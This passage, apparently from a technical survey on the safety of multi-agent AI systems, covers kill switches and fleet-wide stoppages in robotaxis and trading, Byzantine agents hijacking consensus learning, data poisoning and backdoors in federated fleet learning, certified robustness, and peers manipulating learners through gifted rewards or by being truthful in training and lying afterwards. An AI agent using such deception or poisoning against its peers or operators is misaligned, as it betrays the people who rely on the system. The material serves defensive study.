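An operator freezes a policy by ending its training before release, so nothing the agent experiences can change it until the next approved version. This prevents an attacker from corrupting a running agent through the rewards or examples it would otherwise learn from. Freezing doesn't protect against false observations, which were enough to defeat the fully trained StarCraft team in the 2020 experiment. Frozen agents also can't adapt by themselves to changing conditions, something the communicating groups studied by Keren and colleagues did well.

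A safe stop is a fallback for a car that detects a fault or a situation it can't handle. Ideally, the car pulls over somewhere out of the way, but it may have to stop in its lane. The car has to detect that something is wrong, so an attack that makes a dangerous situation look normal won't trigger the stop.

A car uses human assistance when it could continue but its software's confidence is too low. It sends a question to a remote operator and waits for the answer, which is practical only if questions are rare. Breeden said of finance that relying on a human to supervise every agent's every action is "unlikely to be realistic", and the same is true of a large fleet.

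### Limits on orders and on whole markets

Trading firms can cap the size of each order, the number of orders per minute and the total loss. They can also set a price collar, which rejects any order too far from a reference price. Together, these limits cap how much a misled bot can lose.

For example, suppose a share trades at $100. A firm caps each order at 1,000 shares, allows 20 orders a minute and uses a collar that rejects any bid above $105. A misled bot can overpay by at most $5 a share, or $5,000 an order. If staff take three minutes to use the kill switch, the bot can overpay by at most

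$5,000 × 20 × 3 = $300,000

A stop limit of $50,000 would end trading after ten such orders. The main advantage of run-time limits is that the firm can calculate these figures without knowing anything about the attack.

The calculation assumes that the reference price stays at $100. If the collar follows the latest trade instead, it slows a price movement but doesn't cap it. A purchase at $105 raises the ceiling to $110.25, and the sixth purchase at the ceiling costs about $134.

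Each firm's limits also apply only to that firm. If a hundred firms' bots react to the same false signal, they can together push the price far from what the share is worth, even though each bot stays within its limits. A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone once prices have moved by a set amount. In March 2020, US exchanges stopped share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7% from the previous day's close. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening, but it also prevents people from selling when they urgently need to.

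### When a whole fleet stops at once

Run-time limits are difficult mainly because a response that is safe for one agent can cause harm when many agents make it together. This happened in two robotaxi incidents with no known attacker.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly and failed to cross junctions, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

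Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request human confirmation that they have chosen the safest action. According to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crossings that went wrong.

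Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, since a blackout of that size would disrupt traffic in any city, but Waymo has an interest in how the gridlock is explained.

A system that works well on ordinary days can fail in a blackout. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which needs help 1% of the time. If the cars need help independently, about 10 will be waiting at any moment, and a staff of 20 will be enough more than 99% of the time. But if a blackout makes a third of the cars ask for help at once, the same 20 people face 333 requests. If each request takes a minute, the last car waits about 17 minutes. The staffing plan fails even though every car follows its instructions correctly, because the plan assumed that requests would be independent.

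Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the gridlock might mean moving certain cars first. That may be difficult for an operator whose software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

The second incident took place in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road, according to a traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reported that passengers were stranded for hours.

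Police said that all passengers got out safely and that nobody had reported an injury. One video appeared to show a highway collision, and ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) published a photograph of a crash involving a car that had come upon a suddenly stopped robotaxi. The affected vehicles were operating again by the next morning. Police preliminarily blamed a "system malfunction" and were still investigating the exact cause on April 1. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles.

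In San Francisco, the shared points of failure are fairly clear. The cars had the same instructions for dark traffic signals and depended on the same pool of remote staff. In Wuhan, so many cars stopped at about the same time that they probably shared a faulty component, but the police did not identify it in their preliminary finding. It could have been software on the cars, a central server or a network connection. The police also did not establish whether the cars stopped because a safety measure worked as designed or because it failed, though stopping on a ring road was equally dangerous for the drivers behind them in either case.

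Neither incident is known to be an attack, so they are limited evidence about attackers. They show how much disruption follows when a fleet stops, which gives an attacker a reason to try to stop one, but they don't show how hard that would be. Few attackers could black out a third of a city. Triggering enough confirmation requests to overwhelm the remote staff might be easier, but the blackout doesn't show how many requests an attacker could cause or how quickly the operator would notice. An attacker might also do more harm than either incident did, for example by stopping the cars at rush hour along the route to a hospital.

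A similar problem could arise in markets. Suppose many firms use AI agents to continuously quote buying and selling prices, and each agent has a sensible stop limit. A sharp fall in prices could trigger most of those limits at once, and the market would lose its buyers when sellers most needed them. Protective measures can also fail across many firms for simpler reasons. Breeden gave the example of CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, when security software disrupted the firms that had installed it.

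### How defenders of limits can reply

Defenders of run-time limits can argue that the outcome might have been worse without them. A car that isn't sure whether to cross a dark junction may be safer waiting than going. The stoppages stranded passengers and blocked roads, but a hundred cars driving on with a serious fault might have killed people. This argument is more convincing for San Francisco than for Wuhan, where a car stopped in a fast lane was itself a serious hazard.

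They can also argue that operators should design limits for the fleet as well as for each car. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that during the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves. This cleared cars from the junctions and spread out their return. An operator could go further by planning for sudden surges in requests, giving priority to cars that are blocking others, and choosing safe stopping places in advance.

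Waymo responded to the blackout with a software update that lets its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The update should reduce the backlog in a future blackout, but it does so by relaxing a limit. A person may now be less likely to catch the mistake if a car wrongly concludes that a junction is clear.

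Breeden has suggested backups that do not share the main system's weaknesses. When discussing cyber-attacks in the speech, Breeden asked whether important financial firms need completely separate systems to take over in an emergency, or arrangements for one institution to provide another's basic functions. Ukraine launched a programme of this kind for its banks in 2022. A robotaxi company could apply the same principle with a simple pull-over system that needs neither the main driving software nor a network connection. A fault in the main software would then be less likely to leave the car in a live lane, though the extra system would add cost and need its own maintenance.

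These replies make limits more credible, but also make testing more important. Engineers can check a following-distance rule with two cars, but that test can't show what happens when a thousand cars request help at the same time. Developers would need to simulate the whole fleet, its remote staff and the surrounding traffic, including conditions that trigger many limits at once. In finance, Hall would combine limits with testing. According to *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, his 2024 speech also called on firms to test AI traders extensively against each other before using them.

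## The case for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does

Both approaches so far depend on testing. A third group of engineers thinks tests cannot support strong safety claims when an attacker is trying to cause a failure. They want a mathematical guarantee, with explicit assumptions, that no attack of a stated kind and size can push the system past a stated bound.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes this argument for advanced AI in general. Testers who attack a system before release may miss serious failures, and real adversaries will keep looking for them afterwards.

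### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After n clean tests, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is why 3,000 clean scenarios supported a rate below 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example. Supporting a rate ten times lower would take ten times as many clean tests.

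RAND, a US research institute, did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars. It found, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles, so collecting evidence on this scale is now feasible. But Waymo kept changing its software over those miles, and presumably few of the people its cars encountered were trying to make them crash.

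The calculation also ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In a December 2025 post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected that nobody builds a vehicle without other reasons to trust it, so it is more realistic to ask how much confidence the driving adds. The contributor conceded that strong claims are still hard to prove.

The 3/n bound also covers only conditions drawn the same way as the tests, and an attacker can search for others. Suppose one scenario in a million causes a crash. A developer who runs 3,000 random scenarios has a 0.3% chance of finding one that crashes. An attacker with a copy of the simulator who tries 3 million has a 95% chance, and can then stage what they find on a real road.

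Developers can also search for failures, but search results are not independent random draws, so the 3/n bound does not apply. Developers may find no failures simply because they looked in the wrong places.

### How one agent can take over a team's learning

Much of the work on guarantees concerns consensus learning, in which agents learn without a central trainer by averaging their estimates. Each agent sees only its own rewards, but all try to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent estimates that average and the long-term value of each situation. At each step, it corrects both estimates using its own latest reward, sends the resulting parameters to its neighbours, and replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs. This spreads information about all the rewards through the team without any agent revealing its own.

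*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that one dishonest agent can steer the whole team. The attacker follows the normal procedure except that it skips the averaging. It learns from a reward of its own choosing and keeps sending out the result.

A simplified example with a single number shows why this works. Four honest agents report 9, 10, 10 and 11, and the attacker reports 100. If all five reports count equally, the average is 28, and each honest agent adopts it. In the next round, the honest agents report 28 and the attacker still reports 100, so the average rises to 42.4. The honest agents' distance from 100 shrinks by a fifth each round, and after ten rounds they are at about 90.

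In the full method, the honest agents also keep learning from their own rewards, but these corrections must shrink over time for the learning to settle, while the weight on neighbours' reports does not. In the proof, the attacker's estimates settle on values that fit its own reward because it ignores the other agents. Averaging eventually brings all the agents' estimates together, and they can agree only on the attacker's values. The honest agents then choose policies that serve the attacker's objective.

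The researchers also tried the attack on five agents in a six-by-six grid, where each agent had a target cell and lost points for distance and collisions. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets when there was no attacker, but only the attacker did when there was one. This was one small simulation, but its agents used neural networks, whereas the proof covers only linear estimates.

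### Averages that discard the extremes

The usual defence is trimmed averaging, in which each agent discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging. In the example, discarding 9 and 100 lowers the average from 28 to 10.3. A report of 1,000 would give the same result, so a bigger lie doesn't help the attacker. If the attacker reports 0 instead, the agents discard 0 and 11 and get 9.7. The honest average is 10, so the attacker can move the result by only about a third of a point in either direction.

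If up to H agents may be dishonest, each honest agent drops the H highest and H lowest reports and averages the rest. A false report survives only if H others are at least as high and H others are at least as low. At most H − 1 in each group can come from other dishonest agents, so each group includes at least one honest report. The trimmed average therefore stays within the range of the honest reports.

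LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues developed this approach in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013) for networks where each agent knows only what its neighbours report. Trimming discards honest reports along with false ones, so the agents need many connections. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) requires the network to be (2H + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has an agent that hears from r or more agents outside its group. When r is 2H + 1, that agent can discard 2H reports and still keep at least one from outside, which prevents the groups' values from drifting apart.

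When five agents all hear from each other, the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, each of whom hears from at least three outsiders. The network is therefore 3-robust and meets the condition for one dishonest agent. By the same reasoning, a fully connected team needs nine agents to tolerate two dishonest ones and thirteen to tolerate three. A line of cars in which each hears only from the car in front and the car behind does not meet the condition even for one dishonest car.

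Trimming each parameter separately can still give a bad estimate. In Figura, Lin and colleagues' example, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one situation and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They estimate the team average with two parameters, a starting value and a slope. A dishonest agent that always reports 5 and −10 pushes their estimate for the first situation above 3, the highest reward any honest agent receives there. The researchers instead had each agent calculate the prediction error that a neighbour's parameters imply, which is a single number, and trim those errors. This removed the overestimate.

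With this method, the honest agents' policies converge with probability one to somewhere near a local optimum for their own average reward. The proof assumes that every agent can see the full state and every other agent's actions, that the estimates are linear, and that the dishonest agents' behaviour eventually settles. Cars on a public road do not meet the visibility assumption. The researchers also tested a version with neural networks but did not prove that it converges.

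The guarantee covers what a dishonest agent reports, not how it acts. The honest agents learn to do as well as they can with that agent present. If one car keeps driving into the junction out of turn, the others can at best learn to stay out of its way.

Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way. Figura, Lin and colleagues allow such an agent to send each neighbour a different false message, as does *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024). *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attacks on the links between agents.

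A published proof can also contain mistakes. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) translates the main theorem on this kind of trimming into a form a computer can check, and reports imprecise wording in the theorem and several missing steps in the proof. It also provides a checked version, so the result stands.

### Federated learning in vehicle fleets

Federated learning is another way to learn by averaging. Each vehicle trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only its changes to the model, called an update, to a server that combines them. The sensor data stays in the vehicle, but the server has to accept updates from machines that an attacker may control. Recent designs for vehicles use this method mainly to train software that detects cyber-attacks and faults, not to train driving policies. Waymo, for instance, says it trains its driving model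 centrally.

*Scalable Hierarchical AI-Blockchain Framework for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes regional clusters of 100 to 500 vehicles that combine their updates every 30 seconds using a trimmed average. The designers intend the framework to tolerate 30% malicious vehicles and tested it with 20%. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), the server excludes updates that differ sharply from the majority and records where each one came from. The paper acknowledges that this method fails if attackers control too much of the fleet, in which case the operator would have to notice a fall in detection accuracy by other means.

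Clusters make it easier to exceed the limit. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 vehicles in 100 equal clusters. An attacker needs more than 3,000 vehicles to control over 30% of the fleet, but only 31 to control over 30% of one cluster.

Some designs have no server. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir and Erpek (2025) studied vehicles that exchange updates directly while an attacker poisons training data or plants backdoors, which are hidden flaws that take effect only when a chosen trigger appears. They report that vehicles that learned together were more resilient to these attacks than vehicles that learned alone.

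A harder problem is that honest vehicles often have good reasons to disagree, and a trimmed average cannot distinguish an honest outlier from a false report. Suppose five cars report stopping distances of 20, 21, 21, 22 and 60 metres, and only the last car is on ice. The trimmed average discards that car's report and comes out at 21.3 metres.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that such differences lower the share of dishonest participants that any method can tolerate. If f of n participants are dishonest, a meaningful guarantee requires

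f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

where B measures how fast honest participants' proposed changes diverge as their average change grows. When B is 0, the limit is one half. It falls to a third when B is 1 and a sixth when B is 2. A promise to tolerate 30% can therefore hold only if B is below about 1.15, which a designer would have to measure in the fleet itself. Grouping vehicles by region may help, because they share the same weather and roads.

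Trimming can even do worse than a plain average. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng and Li (2024) considered attackers who mislabel some participants' training examples but cannot send arbitrary updates. They proved that the plain average is more robust than the leading robust methods against these attackers when honest data vary enough. An operator therefore has to know which attack to expect before choosing a rule. Attackers also adapt. *XFED* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on robust averaging that does not require the malicious participants to coordinate.

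### Guarantees against altered observations

Trimmed averaging protects agents while they learn. Once agents have finished learning, researchers aim for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that the agents' behaviour stays within a bound under every attack of a stated size.

One method, randomised smoothing, adds different random noise to many copies of an observation and takes the action that the policy chooses most often across them. A small change to the original observation shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the policy's choice for only a limited share of them. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapted the method from image classification to single learning agents.

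Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to teams. If an agent's winning action gets at least a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up at most p₂, no change smaller than R can alter the agent's choice:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The certified radius R is measured in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13.

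A team's radius is essentially the smallest radius among its agents. Errors also accumulate, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample. Mu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and a 1% error rate. Four agents acting for 100 steps need 400 certificates, so about four could be wrong at that rate. The researchers therefore gave less weight to agents whose actions hardly affect the team and limited the expected share of wrong certificates. That limit is a weaker guarantee than 99% confidence that every certificate in a game is right.

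They also calculated a lower bound on the team's total reward. When they could not certify an agent's action, they played out the game with the runner-up action as well, then took the lowest total across all branches.

The certified radii were small. In two simple games with teams of two and four agents, they ranged from 0.012 to 0.017 with the least noise and from 0.031 to 0.038 with the most. The 2020 StarCraft attack changed the Stalker's observation by an average of 8.3 in L1 norm. Even if spread evenly over all 96 numbers, that change is at least about 0.85 in L2 norm, 22 times the largest certified radius. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but certificates this small are suited to slight sensor errors rather than attacks like that one.

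More noise gives a larger radius but can make the policy worse. In the four-agent game, one team's guaranteed reward fell from 19.4 at the lowest noise level to 14 at the highest. Another team, trained with QMIX, had a valid certificate, but its guaranteed reward was −20 at every noise level because the policy was bad to begin with.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues, who showed how false messages can mislead an agent, also developed a defence against them. It works however much an attacker changes each message, as long as the number of false messages is limited. During training, the agent bases each action on k messages picked at random. In use, it works out what it would do for every possible group of k messages, then takes the most common action or, for quantities such as speed, the median.

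The median is safe from manipulation if more than half the groups contain only honest messages. With ten agents, each receives nine messages, which makes 36 possible pairs. If two messages are false, 21 pairs are entirely honest, and the guarantee holds. If three are false, only 15 are, and it does not. Larger groups let the agent use more information at once but tolerate fewer false messages:

| Messages in each group | Possible groups | False messages tolerated |
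|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 |

The resulting action lies within the range that the honest groups suggest. If they suggest speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent will choose a speed in that range. This is usually sensible, but if some honest groups suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, the median could be straight ahead.

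For choices such as "go" or "wait", the winning action must get more votes than the number of groups that could contain a false message. If two of nine messages are false and the agent groups them in pairs, 15 pairs contain at least one false message, so the winner needs at least 16 votes. The agent can check this at every step, but it has no guarantee when the winner gets fewer votes. If the winner gets enough votes at every step, the agent's total reward cannot fall below the worst it could have received by acting on random groups of honest messages.

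The researchers tested voting over pairs of messages in the same food-search and stock-management tasks. With one or two false messages, the victim's reward stayed close to normal. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the agent still did better than an undefended one. Training against simulated attackers, which offers no guarantee, gave no more protection than ordinary training in these tests.

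Voting works best when honest messages overlap. If only one of the nine senders can see a pedestrian, its message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, and the other 28 can outvote those 8. The rule that prevents one car from causing a needless emergency stop with a false message may also block a true warning that only one car can give.

### What the guarantees cost and leave out

The lost performance is a serious obstacle to practical use. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that a smoothed agent's certified reward is far below what the same agent earns without the added noise. Its training method raises the certified reward without giving up certified robustness, so part of the loss comes from how developers train the policy.

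Guarantees against poisoned training data also weaken quickly as the attack grows. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested single agents that learned from a fixed set of records. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the data, one agent's average reward was 68.5 and its certified minimum was 48.8. At 20%, the average was 61.0 and the certified minimum was 23.2. The researchers regard the gap between the average and the minimum as normal for a worst-case bound. It could also mean that a stronger attack would do more damage than the one they tried, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

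Attackers can also avoid the guarantee. Smoothing does not protect against a large change to an observation, and voting on messages does not help if the agent's own radar is wrong. The assumed limits on the number of dishonest agents are also questionable. Sun and colleagues consider it realistic that most messages will be honest, since hacking each channel takes resources. That is reasonable when the attacker has to break into each agent separately, but in a fleet of identical cars, one software flaw could give an attacker access to all of them.

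Defenders of guarantees can reply that every safety claim rests on assumptions, and a proof at least makes them explicit. An operator who knows that the team can tolerate two dishonest members out of ten can try to keep the number at two or fewer, for example by giving each vehicle its own security keys and using more than one supplier. A clean test record gives the operator much less guidance about what to protect.

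Few proponents of such guarantees claim that proof can replace all other safety methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but says current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, though they can miss rare events. It also recommends monitoring systems while they run and says testing remains crucial.

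The Singapore document suggests a more modest use of proof, to verify the measures that contain an AI system instead of the system itself. The following-distance override is a good candidate because it is a short formula, and engineers can prove that it prevents a rear-end collision whatever the neural network does. The proof would still depend on the car measuring the other vehicle's speed correctly and braking as well as the formula requires, which it may not do on a wet road.

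## Whether agents that learn from their peers can be manipulated through that learning

Trimmed averages and voting limit the harm from false reports, but they do not cover everything that agents learn from one another. A peer can also change what an agent learns by sending it rewards, or just by how the peer behaves while the agent is training.

Ordinary security tools do little to stop a peer from manipulating what other agents learn. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, and authentication confirms who sent it, but the attacker here is a legitimate participant with its own keys. A rival company's car can send a reward over an encrypted link with a valid signature, and that reward may still teach the receiving car the wrong behavior. A peer can also mislead others by how it drives, without sending any message.

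Chelărescu considers an agent deceptive when it hides its intentions or convinces other agents that a poor strategy is in their interest. A frozen policy no longer learns, so agents can be manipulated through their learning only during training or in systems that keep learning while they run.

### Rewards that agents send one another

The most developed incentive channel is Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Each agent j learns from a total reward:

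r_j = e_j + Σ g_ij

Here e_j is the reward from the environment, and g_ij is the reward that agent i sends to agent j. The sum covers all the other agents. Each agent uses a separate neural network to set the rewards it sends, based on what it observes and what the others have just done.

LIO training repeats three steps. The agents play an episode, and each recipient adjusts its policy using its total reward, including incentives from other agents. The agents then play again with the new policies. Finally, each giver adjusts its incentives to increase its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a penalty for what it gave. The incentives therefore change other agents' behaviour for the giver's benefit. As with any incentive channel, the recipient has to trust the giver's judgement, and LIO gives it no way to refuse the incentives.

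The paper illustrates the method with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent has to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door. The agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point, and the agent that leaves earns 10. An agent that considers only its own reward will not pull, since staying put earns 0. If its partner gives it 2 points for pulling, it gains 1 point overall, so pulling becomes the better choice. The partner then leaves, and the pair collects 9 points from the environment.

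The payment works because it depends on the agent's action. If the partner instead sent 100 points whatever the agent did, pulling would earn 99 and staying would earn 100, so the agent would still be better off staying. Only the difference between the two actions matters, so a small payment for the wrong action is more dangerous than a huge unconditional one. If the original payment is in place and a third agent pays 2 points for staying put, pulling still earns 1 but staying earns 2, so the door remains shut.

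Yang and colleagues also paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. The LIO agent learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate. A payment of slightly more than 1 point is enough, because the partner then loses less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too.

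Whether this is exploitation depends on what the payment is worth. If it is money, the partner's owner has made a fair trade. If it is only a number in the learning algorithm, the owner gets −3 instead of the −2 it would get if both agents defected, even though its agent's total reward is higher. In this game, the researchers set the charge for giving to zero, so the LIO agent lost no reward by paying. Yang and colleagues left open how to prevent an agent from using payments to exploit others.

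Misplaced rewards can change behaviour even without an attacker. In the game Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. One agent that had cleaned consistently stopped temporarily after its partner rewarded the wrong actions.

Gifting is a simpler method, in which sending a reward is one of the actions an agent can choose. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses as much as the recipient gains:

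r_i = e_i − g and r_j = e_j + g

In the budgeted version of gifting, the giver can give away a fixed amount of reward per episode. Chelărescu reports that Lupu and Precup, who introduced gifting in 2020, had the most success when the gift was deducted from the giver's own reward.

Chelărescu also describes a hypothetical attack that uses gifts in Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only if the agents leave enough unpicked. An agent that could give unlimited rewards might use them to get the others to explore less, then keep most of the apples for itself.

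Gifts can also create dependence. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) studied a hunting game in which an agent that hunts alone receives a heavy penalty. A gift reduces the recipient's risk and encourages it to join the hunt, but the game may then settle into a pattern where one agent's behaviour depends on receiving the gift. An attacker could establish such a pattern, then stop giving when this would do the other agents the most harm.

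### What happened when a robot abused the channel

*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of these risks. The researchers built Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma in a robot simulator using LIO agents, made one robot the attacker, and ran each experiment ten times.

Two of the attacks used the incentive channel. In the first, the attacker ignored the rewards it received but kept sending rewards to the other robots. It consistently earned more than they did. The attack also helped the team learn faster in Escape Room. With two robots, learning took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000. A likely reason is that the attacker, which ignores rewards for pulling the lever, heads for the door early in training, and the others adapt to it.

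In the second attack, the robot sent every other robot a constant 50 points, five times the largest reward in the game. The team had some success during the first 1,800 episodes, while the robots were still exploring, and then its success rate dropped sharply. LIO's own incentive network can send at most 2 points at a time in Escape Room, but the attack worked because the recipients did not check that limit.

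The other two attacks changed what the robot did. In one it stood still, and in the other it learned to minimize its own reward. Both defeated the team when the task needed every robot, as in the two-robot game and a four-robot game that required three robots at the lever. When two of four robots were enough to open the door, the team had one to spare and still reached the best result. Spare capacity protected the StarCraft teams in much the same way. These two attacks provide little evidence about learning from peers, because a task that needs four robots will fail if one refuses to work, however the other three learn.

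### Whether a huge gift stops an agent from learning

Nikkhoo and colleagues' explanation of the constant gift's effect is wrong as stated, although the attack can work for other reasons. They argue that the gift swamps every other reward, so the total is about the same whatever the agent does. The learning gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, would then become zero.

The robots learn by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Suppose an agent pulls the lever with probability p, which depends on an adjustable number θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With learning rate β, the average change in θ is

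β × p × (1 − p) × (R_pull − R_stay)

A constant gift adds the same amount to R_pull and R_stay, so it cancels. The gradient keeps the value it had before the gift.

The gift does make each update much noisier. Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent's partner pays it 2 points for pulling, so that pulling earns 1 and staying earns 0. After each attempt, θ rises by 0.5β if the agent pulled and doesn't change if it stayed. With an extra 50 points for either action, θ rises by 25.5β if the agent pulled and falls by 25β if it stayed. The average change is still 0.25β, but the standard deviation is 101 times larger, so the agent would need about 10,000 times as many attempts to estimate the average equally well.

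With a learning rate of 0.1, one attempt raises the probability of the action the agent happened to try from 50% to more than 90%. The agent then mostly repeats that action and learns little about the alternative. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour and shows that it depends on the baseline, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. A baseline that is too low makes the learner commit to whatever it has just done, and a large gift with no baseline has the same effect. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this account, finding that a good baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. Yang and colleagues used plain policy gradient in Escape Room, so their agents did not have the protection of a baseline.

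Methods that learn action values have a related weakness. If all the Q-values start at 0 and the agent first tries staying put, a gift of 50 raises the value of staying while the untried action remains at 0, so an agent that usually takes the highest-valued action will keep staying. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that adding a positive constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged but discourages exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) added constants of up to 5 points to the reward of a single agent that tuned a search algorithm. With the positive constants, the agent failed completely on all but the smallest problems.

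Noise would not consistently favour the attacker, because the agent in the example is about as likely to get stuck on pulling as on staying. Episode length gives a more systematic explanation. In Yang and colleagues' version of Escape Room, an episode ends when someone leaves or after five steps. An agent that receives 50 points at every step collects 250 if nobody leaves, but only 99 if it pulls the lever and its partner leaves on the second step. The partner gets 110 for leaving, including 10 for reaching the door. If the robots' version ended episodes the same way, the gift made keeping the door shut the best policy.

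*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant to every reward can change which policies are best only if episodes vary in length. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports an example from training, in which agents that received only positive rewards let each episode run to the time limit instead of finishing the task.

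Developers can therefore weaken this attack with little effort by subtracting a well-chosen baseline and keeping episodes the same length. Neither change stops an attacker who gives a small reward for the wrong action.

### Influence, fairness and imitation

Some agents reward themselves for affecting others. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agent k the reward

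r_k = α × e_k + β × c_k

where e_k comes from the environment, c_k measures influence, and α and β set their weights. To calculate c_k, the agent asks how each other agent j would have behaved if k had acted differently:

c_k = Σ D_KL[p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j)]

The first term in the brackets is j's probability of each action given what k did. The second is that probability averaged over everything k might have done. D_KL measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match.

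*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward formula does not distinguish between good and bad influence. Suppose two cars meet at a junction, and the second goes 90% of the time when the first waits and 10% of the time when the first pulls out. If the first car does each equally often, the second goes 50% of the time on average, and the first receives the same influence reward, 0.37, for giving way as for forcing the second to stop.

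Jaques and colleagues found that these rewards increased cooperation in two games. In one, an agent moved only when it was pursuing an apple, and others that couldn't see the apple learned to rely on its movement as a signal. An attacker that had earned the same trust could send them the wrong way by moving when there was no apple.

Jaques and colleagues accepted that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways, but argued that rewarding influence through messages avoids the problem. The listener learns only from environment rewards, so it will ignore messages that don't help it. This argument is reasonable while the sender is consistent and the listener is still learning, but it does not cover a sender that is truthful throughout training and lies afterwards. The sender's own reward does not necessarily discourage lying either. In one of the games, the best results came from rewarding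 messages only for their influence.

Inequity aversion makes an agent care about unequal rewards. For two agents, a common form is

u_i = r_i − λ × max(r_j − r_i, 0) − μ × max(r_i − r_j, 0)

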